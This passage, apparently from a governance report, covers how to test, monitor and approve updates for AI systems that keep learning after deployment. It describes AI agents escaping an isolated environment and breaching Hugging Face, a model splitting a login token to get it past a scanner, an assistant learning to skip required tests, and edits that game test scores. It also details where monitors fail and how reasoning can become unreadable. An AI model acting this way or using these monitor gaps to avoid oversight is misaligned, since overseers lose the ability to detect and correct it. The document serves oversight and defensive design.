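This calculation assumes that the simulation reproduces real use, which is the hardest condition to meet. It also assumes that the tests detect every failure. If they detect only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2 per cent. Finally, it assumes that the paths are independent. If the supplier uses only 30 simulated companies with ten copies each, and all copies at one company end the same way, it effectively has 30 paths, and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent. The calculation doesn't hold for attackers, because they choose their paths rather than sampling them at random.

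### Choosing what to test

An operator can combine four approaches, each of which misses something different.

| Approach | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Test every update | A test suite before each update takes effect | Harm the suite doesn't measure |
| Test at intervals | One suite per interval | Faults that arise between tests |
| Test a sample of instances | One suite for each sampled copy | Rare faults and unusual users |
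| Release only tested snapshots | Slower learning and a full suite per release | Anything users' copies still learn after release |

Testing every update can fail even when the operator has the resources to do it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple grid world in which an agent must reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. With either of two updates, the agent gets there with the same score in the same number of steps, but one update makes it displace the sushi. An approval test that records only the score and the number of steps cannot distinguish the two updates, wherever the passing mark is set.

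Their remedy is to build an alternative update with the same test results but visibly different behaviour, run both from the same saved state, and have a language model judge which is less safe. This raised the chance of ranking a harmful update as riskier than a harmless one from 76 to 94 per cent in the grid worlds, and from 68 to 83 per cent with memories for customer-service agents. But each update needs many extra runs, such as 200 to compare ten alternatives on 20 tasks. The update judged safer may also be unsafe, because the method only compares two options.

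Small losses can add up even if each update passes. If the company compares each night's adapter with the previous one and tolerates a loss of 0.2 percentage points, the system could lose 20 points over 100 nights. The company should compare every version with the one it originally approved. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, applies this rule to successive weight updates. It also repeats the training to separate the effects of training order from ordinary variation between runs.

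Testing at intervals uses fewer resources but lets faults last longer. With a monthly test that takes four days, a fault that appears at a random time goes undetected for about 19 days on average, even if the test never misses it.

Sampling suits a supplier with thousands of separate copies. If 100 of 10,000 copies are faulty, a random sample of 300 has only about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. If ten are faulty, that chance is about 74 per cent. The supplier could also test copies with unusually long memories, unusual permissions or many complaints, but should report those results separately because copies chosen this way don't represent the whole group.

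Releasing only tested snapshots restores the fixed system that ordinary evaluations need. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies developing powerful continual learners will keep them mostly internal and release snapshots as fast as they can test them. Users would then get what the system learns late, and the developer's own staff would still work with the untested version. For the coding assistant, a tested adapter would be four to eight nights behind. That seems a short delay, but the company would still have to test the notes and skill files, which change during the day.

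### Expiry dates and retest triggers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid and what should trigger a new test. It acknowledges that no mature method exists for setting these limits. Until one does, an operator can simulate how the system might change, use the simulations to set a cautious expiry date for the test results, and state the assumptions behind that date.

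Suppose the assistant leaks passwords in 0.5 per cent of test jobs at release, and the company accepts at most 2 per cent. On the worst simulated path, the rate rises by 0.05 percentage points per update. The result should then expire after

(2 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 30 updates.

These figures are invented, and the formula assumes a steady rise. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent that behaved well for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed, so an expiry date alone isn't enough. The company's test report might read: "This result covers the assistant as copied on 1 March, including its notes and skill files. It expires after 30 nightly updates, or earlier if any retest trigger occurs."

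Sensible triggers for a retest include a new tool or permission, a change to the learning signal, a new version of the main model, a new group of users, and a serious incident. After repairing a fault, the company should let a copy of the system resume learning and then test it again, because notes or skills derived from the original mistake could bring the fault back.

A short nightly test can also trigger a full retest. Suppose the nightly test has 200 jobs and the approved version fails 2 per cent of them. If the company orders a full retest whenever 11 or more jobs fail, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. If the true failure rate rises to 5 per cent, the test has about a 42 per cent chance of raising the alarm on any one night, and about a 93 per cent chance within five nights. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more unnecessary four-day retests.

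## Monitoring the system while it learns

Tests examine copies of the assistant at particular times. Between tests, the company needs monitors, which are people or programs that watch the running system and raise alerts. Learning complicates their work because each monitor is set up on one version of the assistant, which then changes.

### Five channels to watch

Few overseers have access to all five of the channels below.

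| Channel | What it reveals | Who can usually see it | How learning weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Harmful requests, and material the system may learn from | Operator and supplier, within privacy rules | The same request starts to produce different behaviour |
| Actions | What the system did | Operator | New scripts and tools put many steps behind one command |
| Written reasoning | Plans, before the system acts on them | Supplier; the operator may get only a summary | The reasoning may become harder to read or leave more out |
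| Stored memory | What the system has retained as text | Operator | The volume grows, and the text may not show its effect |
| Internal activity | Tendencies that may not appear in the answers | Whoever runs the weights | New weights can change what a measured pattern means |

Learning can move the evidence of a problem to places people can't read. Suppose an engineer has written a note telling the assistant to skip the slow payment tests, and she now asks it to prepare a release. Her request looks normal. The action log shows no payment tests, but a reviewer would have to check for a missing step to notice. The assistant's reasoning might mention her note, and a reviewer could have found the note itself earlier. But once the assistant has learned the habit through nightly training, it may skip the tests with no note to find and no mention of one in its reasoning.

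The company should rely most on the action log, because ordinary software outside the model writes it and because most of the harm a coding agent can do happens through its actions.

Monitoring a model's internal activity requires special access. An activation probe is a small program that uses the numbers inside a running neural network to estimate whether a particular pattern, such as one associated with deception, is present. A company that reaches the model only through a supplier's interface can't install one. When a system learns by keeping notes, the network itself doesn't change, so an existing probe still runs on the network it was built for, though the text being processed is unfamiliar. A new adapter changes the internal activity directly, so the company should recheck the probe after each round of training.

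Suppliers often see more of an assistant's written reasoning than their customers do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends leaving the reasoning unrestricted for monitors and suggests that a separate model could summarise it for users. An operator who receives only the summary depends on the summariser to report the assistant's reasoning accurately.

### Predicting harm from a sequence of actions

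A harmful result can come from steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it outside the company. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. The paper's "safety drift" happens within a single task and doesn't require learning.

After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether people can undo what it has done. Fixed rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From recorded runs, the researchers estimated the chance of moving from each level to every other level in one step, and arranged these chances in a table *P*. The chance that an agent now at level *i* will commit a violation within *h* steps is

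[*P*ʰ]ᵢ,violated

where *P*ʰ is the table multiplied by itself *h* times. If an agent had a 13 per cent chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stayed at the same level, the chance within five steps would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent. The researchers' own figure for the mild level, which has that 13 per cent risk, is 46 per cent, because agents also move to other levels. The monitor intervenes when the probability passes a threshold set for the type of task.

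The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and tested the monitor on 72 of the runs. It detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7 per cent), with an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2 per cent of safe runs.

These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works. The rules that supply its risk levels also define what counts as a violation, so it predicts when its own rules will classify a run as harmful. Those rules are based on which tool the agent used, not what it sent, so a properly anonymised summary could count as a leak. By this standard, all 100 communication runs ended in a violation. The test runs also came from the same 40 tasks as the runs used to build the monitor. There were so few test runs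 that the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 27 per cent.

Dhodapkar and Pishori add that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from their assumptions. If any agent always has some chance of reaching a state it can't leave, the probability that it does so approaches 100 per cent as the number of steps grows without limit.

### Why a monitor misfires after learning

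Many monitors score each action and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by examining the released version. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful actions each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the company sets the threshold so that 0.5 per cent of harmless actions and 90 per cent of harmful ones exceed it. If learning then raises the scores of harmless actions by about half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate climbs to 2 per cent. If learning lowers the scores of harmful actions by the same amount, the monitor catches only 78 per cent of them.

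False alarms and missed warnings can happen in the same month. The assistant might learn to use a new deployment service that legitimately needs a login, and its unfamiliar commands set off alerts all day. It might also save a script that collects error logs, some of which contain passwords. From then on it runs the script with one short command, and a monitor that used to detect the assistant opening password files records only that command.

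The closest measurements come from the *SAFETYDRIFT* experiments. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, while in technical tasks the chance stayed below 5 per cent at every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that a monitor tuned for communication would raise too many alerts on system administration, and that one tuned for administration would miss leaks in communication. They compared types of work, not one agent before and after learning, but their conclusion may also apply to an agent whose work changes as it learns, such as a coding assistant that learns to answer customers' emails.

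Predictions go out of date in the same way. If the assistant's risk of a violation rises from 1 to 3 per cent per step, its risk of at least one violation within ten steps rises from about 10 to 26 per cent, but a monitor using the old table would still predict 10 per cent.

Recalibration keeps the threshold matched to the current system. For the coding assistant it could work like this:

1. The company keeps a set of confirmed harmful actions, and a random sample of recent actions that people have checked and found harmless.
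2. After every change to the assistant's weights or tools, or to the monitor itself, it runs the monitor on both sets.
3. If the false-alarm rate or the catch rate has moved too far, it changes the threshold or repairs the monitor.
4. It adds new harmful examples whenever the assistant gains a tool, since the old examples don't show how that tool could cause harm.

With 100 harmful examples, chance rarely moves the measured catch rate by more than about six percentage points, so a fall from 90 to 78 per cent would stand out. False alarms are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more examples. Among 2,000 harmless actions, the company would expect 10 alerts at the original rate and 40 at the higher one.

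The company shouldn't recalibrate by treating last week's behaviour as normal, for the same reason it shouldn't compare each night's adapter only with the previous one. Moving the threshold also can't restore lost accuracy. If harmful and harmless actions have come to look alike, a higher threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more harmful actions, so the monitor needs better evidence.

### Measuring changes in disposition

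A shift in the assistant's tendencies might cause no harmful action for weeks, so the company also needs to measure those tendencies directly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calibrates such a measurement, much as a laboratory checks its scales. If a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, the model may have changed, or the difference may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model.

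The instrument is a fixed set of questions that a model answers before and after a change. A second model sorts the answers into categories. One group of 30 questions tests whether the model declines resources and access that its task doesn't need, and another group of 30 tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions comes in six wordings, which makes 180 probes per group. A further 35 items are plainly harmful requests from an existing benchmark.

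Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference was zero, as expected. The scatter around zero is the noise floor, which a real change must exceed to be detectable. With this number of probes, the instrument reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the model judging them, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

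Kaplan treats the six wordings of a question as one unit because a model tends to answer them alike. Counting each wording separately would overstate the evidence, as it would with copies from the same simulated company. At a rate of 10 per cent, 180 independent probes would give a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.2 percentage points, but the actual standard error could be as high as 5.5. An operator who relied on the smaller figure could mistake noise for drift.

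Next, Kaplan caused drift on purpose by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers without reasoning first, and its answers and internal activity shifted together as the harmful share of its training data grew. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before it answers. Its internal activity also shifted steadily, but its answers stayed indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until three-quarters of the data were harmful, and they shifted clearly only at 90 per cent.

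When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers shifted steadily too. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and meaningless filler text appeared to hide about half as much as real reasoning. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, which counts against the idea that the model planned something harmful and then gave a harmless answer.

An operator can shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and that change alone might expose drift that had built up for months, so the coding company should measure its assistant with reasoning both on and off. It should also report each tendency separately, because in Kaplan's preliminary run the overall score across seven dimensions didn't change even though two of the dimensions clearly did.

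The sensitivity figures don't transfer to the assistant, because Kaplan tested two small models in a chat format, after deliberate fine-tuning rather than gradual learning at work. Kaplan also chose the two tendencies because they had shifted most in the preliminary run, though the reported results come from new questions. The company can still copy the procedure. It could question the approved version twice to find its own noise floor, then question a copy of the current version every week. The judge has to stay the same, because its biases cancel out only if it rates both versions the same way. If the supplier updates the judge, the company should have the new one re-rate the old answers.

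The company also needs to take the measurement even if a supplier's model has kept its name, because its behaviour may have changed. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Written reasoning can give a monitor its earliest warning, since a model may state a plan before carrying it out. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, investigate whether further training makes that reasoning unreadable. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, a method that rewards a model for reaching a final answer that software can check. If *x* is the task, *c* the written reasoning and *y* the correct answer, training tries to raise

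P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) P(*y* | *x*, *c*),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning *c*. Nothing in this expression depends on whether a person can read *c*. If a clear explanation and a private shorthand both lead to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, they earn the same reward. If the shorthand succeeds 82 per cent of the time, training favours it.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

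average over *x* of D(human writing | *x* ‖ model's writing | *x*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. It grows without limit as the model assigns less and less probability to text that people would write. They prove that RLVR by itself puts no upper limit on this drift. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples, does impose a limit, because the examples stay a fixed distance from human writing. They also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach.

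These theorems establish what training permits, but they don't predict how much drift an ordinary product will show. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may need very little drift for acceptable performance. The proof about the cap also covers cases where the answers change but the wording of the reasoning doesn't, so it doesn't show that useful reasoning must become illegible.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that language drift arises on new kinds of task for which the original model lacks a suitable way of reasoning. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data also developed different language. If a supplier has thousands of copies learning separately, a monitor might be able to follow one copy's reasoning but not another's.

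If the coding assistant's adapter learns each night by imitating accepted code changes and readable explanations, the theoretical limit applies, though it may be loose. If the training rewards only acceptance by the engineer, no such limit applies. The company can check readability by giving a reviewer a sample of the assistant's reasoning each week and asking them to predict what the assistant did next. If the predictions get worse, the reasoning has become less useful for oversight, whatever the cause.

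A model's written reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring even when it stays readable. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people or programs can monitor the model through its reasoning, according to The Stack. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the model's growing control over its written reasoning, which is a different problem from unreadable language. Astra does not learn after release, so the decline arose before then.

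### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. It has since expanded the system, which it describes in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* summarises how the layers work:

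- **Layer 0:** activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
- **Layer 1:** a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- **Layer 2:** an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
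- **Layer 3:** for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically. Frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go directly to the reviewer model without passing through the probes.

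OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the company is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A system that is still learning needs this sampling even more, because its new behaviour may not resemble anything its probes were built to find.

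OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

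These figures are OpenAI's own and come from training and evaluation, not from a deployed system that keeps learning. The September case is still relevant because reinforcement learning was changing the model's weights while the monitors were running. But OpenAI controlled the tasks and the environment, and could stop the run without cutting off customers. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already studied that incident when it strengthened the system. Neither case gives a detection rate, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post contains none. Outside evaluators found flaws in the version in use until 21 July and had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

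Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two related models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. An operator who replaces a monitor's model should expect to retune and recalibrate the monitor.

A system that learns from a monitor's verdicts is in effect trained against that monitor, so the learning signal has to exclude those verdicts. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers an alert.

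Operators who buy monitoring need some way to judge it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a developer check specific claims about its monitors, including whether they cover all internal uses, whether they would detect a serious incident, and whether people have good reason to trust the monitors themselves. For a learning system, evaluators need to date each answer, because a new tool can open a gap in coverage and a new adapter can reduce the catch rate.

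### How many reviewers the assistant needs

Suppose the coding assistant takes 100,000 actions a day, or 500 for each engineer, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and raises false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the rest. The daily number of alerts is

10 × 0.9 + 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 509.

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, a full day's work for roughly five people. Only nine alerts are real, or one in 57. If learning increases the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, the monitor produces about 2,009 alerts a day, of which one in 223 is real, and the company needs about 21 reviewers.

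The *SAFETYDRIFT* monitor would also need about 15 people to review its false alerts. If each job takes eight actions, the assistant does 12,500 jobs a day, and a false-alarm rate of 11.8 per cent per job would produce about 1,475 false alerts a day.

Even these estimates hold only if reviewers stay attentive through a whole day of mostly harmless cases. In hospitals, staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. OpenAI seems to face a similar limit. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from keeping alerts active around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts about most other work go out during office hours, and for internal Codex traffic OpenAI has switched these alerts off. This suggests what one company's staff can handle, but it doesn't show how often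 tired reviewers make mistakes. The coding company could measure that by mixing known harmful cases into the review queue and counting how many its reviewers miss.

Tiered review reduces the number of alerts that reach people. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, describes the same basic design at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where probes that need little compute screen traffic and a language model examines what they flag. Both systems look for misuse by people, so their results don't show that tiered review would catch an agent whose own behaviour has drifted.

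For the coding assistant, suppose a reviewer model checks the 509 alerts, correctly dismissing 95 per cent of the false ones and wrongly dismissing one in ten of the real ones. People then receive about 33 alerts a day, which take less than three hours to review. But the two stages together catch 81 per cent of harmful actions, down from 90. The reviewer model also needs information that the first monitor lacked, such as the surrounding conversation or the contents of a script. Otherwise it may misinterpret the assistant's new behaviour in the same way as the first monitor.

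Random sampling like OpenAI's would help the company find out what the first monitor misses. A 5 per cent sample of the actions that raised no alert would contain about 5,000 a day. While the monitor catches nine of the ten harmful actions each day, the sample includes a missed one about once every 20 days. If learning cuts the catch rate to 50 per cent, five get past each day, and the sample includes one about every four days. The reviewer model would still have to recognise them, and the change would take weeks to become clear. Rerunning the monitor on known harmful actions is faster but covers only harm that somebody has already thought of.

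### Who receives the alerts

An operator can't assume the supplier's staff will respond to flagged cases. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of external use doesn't routinely send them to its own human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Diario TI adds that this monitoring covers only the most cyber-capable models, and only some of the ways customers can call them. The coding company therefore has to find out which of its traffic is covered and choose its own staff to respond.

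The engineer using the system shouldn't be the only person who gets the alert. She may be the one who asked for the shortcut, and she can't see that the same habit has reached 199 colleagues. Each kind of alert should go to someone who can act on it without needing permission from a manager who wants the work finished.

| Alert | Who receives it | What they can do on their own authority |
|---|---|---|
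| Exposed login, or an action outside the assistant's permissions | Security staff on call | Suspend the assistant's account and revoke its logins |
| Change in measured disposition, or a sudden rise in alerts | The testers and the owner of the learning signal | Stop the nightly training |
| Monitor misses known harmful actions | The person who maintains the monitor | Require human approval for the affected kind of work |
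| Bad habit in one engineer's copy | The engineer and her team leader | Switch off the stored notes for that engineer |

Reviewers also need the evidence behind the alert, including the relevant transcript, the notes the assistant retrieved, and the adapter version that was running. Without it, they can't tell a faulty update from an unusual request or judge whether to undo the update.

Response times have to fit the learning schedule. If an alert arrives at six in the evening and nobody reads it until nine the next morning, the assistant has trained overnight, and the behaviour that triggered the alert may now be part of the adapter that all 200 engineers use. The company can keep someone on call until training begins, or make the training program wait while a serious alert is open. OpenAI is working on a similar safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert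 within 30 minutes.

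## Approving, limiting and reversing what the system learns

Monitoring finds a bad lesson only after the assistant has learned it. The company can stop some bad lessons earlier by requiring approval before an update takes effect. The assistant can then propose changes but must not be able to install them, so only separate software should have permission to write to the live notes, skill files and adapter.

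### From proposal to release

For the coding assistant, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The assistant writes each proposed note, skill edit or script to a queue outside the running system. The nightly training saves its new adapter there too.
2. Screening software rejects proposals that contain passwords, come from someone without the authority to set the rule, or rely on work that skipped a required test.
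3. The company installs the remaining proposals on a copy of the assistant. It tests the copy on the problems that prompted the changes and on a fixed set of other tasks, including harmful requests.
4. Ten of the 200 engineers use the new version for five days, while the others keep the approved one.
5. Throughout the trial, the company keeps a snapshot of the approved version, with its adapter, notes, skill files, software and permissions all saved at the same moment.
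6. If the trial goes well, everyone gets the new version. If it doesn't, the ten engineers go back to the snapshot.

The queue needs a check for outdated proposals. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent that revises its own strategy files. The agent's software stores each proposal with a copy of the file to be changed, and checks that the live file still matches that copy before installing the change. Without this check, approving an older proposal on Friday could overwrite a correction made on Wednesday.

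The system shouldn't screen its own proposals. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), one model writes the updates and a separate judge model screens them. The judge looks for edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the agent's files, which would raise test scores without teaching the agent anything general. It sends a rejected edit back with an explanation, and the software abandons the edit after a fixed number of revisions. Without that limit, the first model could keep revising an edit until it passed. A harmful edit with a 10 per cent chance of passing each review has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

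Some changes are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got a login token past a scanner by splitting it into two fragments and rejoining them when the program ran. The company running the system should therefore screen each day's proposals together as well as one by one.

Testing the copy on other tasks matters because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote rules for themselves after failures. An outside program kept a rule only if it helped with the original failure and didn't worsen results on protected tasks by more than a fixed margin. The program rejected 383 proposals across 16 matched runs. Rules that helped with the original failure but did damage elsewhere were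 common enough to materially affect its decisions.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) presents a gate that also looks for cases where each lesson fails before saving it. The gate estimates how much the lesson helps, how often it fails and how much it harms older abilities, with a separate threshold for each. It can also send back an overly broad lesson to be narrowed, as it did with one that covered every request containing the word "reschedule". It accepted a lesson about booking return flights after finding no failures in 16 tests. By the calculation used earlier for 300 simulated companies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

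The five-day trial can reveal rarer faults. Ten engineers give the assistant about 625 jobs a day, based on the earlier rate of 12,500 a day for the whole company. A fault that affects one job in 1,000 has a 46 per cent chance of appearing on the first day and a 96 per cent chance of appearing within five days, though somebody still has to notice it. The trial should measure things the training didn't reward. OpenAI's user trial of the withdrawn GPT-4o update failed to do this.

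### Automatic, sampled and human approval

The table compares three ways to approve the assistant's 2,000 notes a day, at one minute of human attention per note.

| Method | Human work per day | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests decide | Only maintenance of the tests | Minutes | Misses harm the tests don't measure |
| Automatic tests decide, and people check 5 per cent afterwards | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Minutes | Most bad notes that pass the tests take effect unseen |
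| People approve every note | About 33 hours | Up to a working day, or longer over a weekend | Reviewers tire and start approving by habit |

Sampling is better at finding patterns than at stopping individual mistakes. If two bad notes a day pass the tests, a 5 per cent sample includes one of them about every ten days.

*AllPath* gives a small example of what human review can add. Over 17 days in August, the trading agent's nightly review produced six proposals. The operator approved four and rejected two, both of which had passed the automatic checks. The operator disagreed with the agent's view of the market, and the checks offered no way to choose between two consistent views. Human review changed the outcome, but the example doesn't show that the operator was right. Six proposals in 17 days is also a very light workload.

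*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stricter approval for updates that could do wider damage. Some products already have controls on what they learn. Google's Gemini CLI extracts memories and skills automatically but applies them only after someone approves them. Claude Code keeps a separate memory for each code repository and lets people inspect and edit it. Prime Agent shows its update history and lets people roll updates back.

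The coding company could combine these approaches. An engineer's own notes could take effect after automatic tests, and reviewers could check a sample. Skill files reach all 200 engineers, so a person should approve each edit. At 15 edits a day and ten minutes each, that would take two and a half hours a day. Nobody can read an adapter, so its approver would have to judge it by the test results and the record of its training data. Security staff should always have to approve changes to permissions or to the startup program.

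### Limiting drift from the tested version

A drift limit is a cap on how far the running system may move from the version that passed its tests. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, used earlier for language drift, can measure how badly the current system's probabilities predict the tested system's outputs. For one prompt *x*, it is

KL(*x*) = Σ p(*y* | *z*₀, *x*) ln [ p(*y* | *z*₀, *x*) / p(*y* | *z*, *x*) ],

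where the sum covers every possible output *y*, *z*₀ is the tested state and *z* is the current one. If the two versions behave identically, the result is zero. If the company sorts outputs only into refusals and compliance, a fall in refusals from 98 to 80 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.15. The drift limit then applies to the average:

average over *x* of KL(*x*) ≤ limit.

To estimate how much the two versions differ on full answers, the company samples answers from the tested version and compares the probabilities that each version assigns to them. This requires access to those probabilities, which a supplier's interface may not provide.

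The average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the tested assistant refuses a certain request 99.4 per cent of the time and the current one complies 99.4 per cent of the time. The divergence on that prompt is about 5. If such requests make up one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average rises by only

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005.

A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 on every prompt moves the average 20 times as much as the lost refusal does. A limit on the average strict enough to catch the lost refusal would therefore block almost all learning. A random sample of 10,000 prompts also has a 37 per cent chance of containing no request of the kind the system used to refuse.

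The company can set separate limits for sensitive groups of prompts. If the system has stopped refusing five of 500 harmful requests, the average KL divergence for that group is 0.05, a hundred times the figure above. The company should also count harmful answers directly, because KL divergence depends on wording as well as conduct. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project to adapt large models. The project measured both KL divergence over a set of anchor prompts and, separately, the rate of misaligned answers, but it used these measures to compare training settings, not to control a system learning in use.

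The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically re-evaluating a system when its measured drift is excessive. It also proposes monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers could identify the 50 features responsible for refusals, for example, they could check after every batch of updates whether those features still worked, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. However, the Initiative says mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns don't yet exist.

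### The creeping baseline

The small nightly losses described in the section on testing can get past an approval gate too. Suppose the tested assistant refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and each nightly update costs 0.3 percentage points. If the gate allows a loss of up to one point compared with the previous night, every update passes. After *n* nights, the refusal rate is

98 − 0.3*n*,

which is 80 per cent after 60 nights. If the gate also compares each candidate with the original version, the same one-point limit blocks the fourth update, because the total loss would reach 1.2 points.

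Large cumulative losses are also easier to measure than small nightly ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 98 to 97.7 per cent, the company would need to put about 37,000 independent requests to each version, but a fall to 80 per cent is easy to detect with 200. *PACE* (2026), a method for small agents that revise themselves, compares certain edits with the current version on only 12 examples, so one answer moves the score by more than eight percentage points. A later full evaluation can trigger a rollback.

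If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can lead to a much worse drug. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the same process with medical software. Accuracy regularly declined under approval policies that didn't guarantee a limit on errors. Two policies with such a guarantee controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful changes they would have approved without it.

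Those guarantees may not hold for a system like the coding assistant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that they require all the data to come from the same distribution, but a company's work changes. The software's maker may also change how it generates updates after seeing earlier results.

Approval errors accumulate even with the right comparison. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of harmful updates, about three of every 60 harmful updates get through. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits the total chance of wrongly approving an edit and gives each successive edit a smaller share of that limit. With a 5 per cent limit, for example, the first edit could get 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5. The tenth edit would then get only 0.005 per cent,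 and a test that strict may need very many cases to approve anything. The method runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the old one when the result is unclear. But it measures gains in task reward over the previous version, so the company would still need to test the new version's refusals against the original's.

The original version can't remain the standard for everything, because its knowledge of software libraries goes out of date. The company should update its coding tests but keep the standard for refusals and credential handling fixed, unless a named person decides to change it.

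### Designs that keep learning within limits

Developers can separate the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed. The Oxford researchers propose keeping safety behaviour in stable components. *PACE* prevents the agent from editing or deleting some of its basic functions. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) reports that large systems in production almost always learn through adapters or selected layers, mainly to limit forgetting. These parts are easier to remove, but they still affect everything the system does. An adapter adds *BA* to the fixed weights *W*, so it can overturn a refusal without changing *W*. None of these sources tests whether the separation preserves refusals.

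Another design uses update rules that settle down instead of amplifying differences. A simple version pulls the system back towards its tested state each night. If a fraction *c* of the earlier departure remains and each update adds at most *s*, the total distance can never exceed

*s* / (1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 1, the maximum is 10 units. The drawback is that a lesson fades to about 4 per cent of its original strength after 30 nights if nothing reinforces it. The limit also applies only to the distance the rule measures, and a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour.

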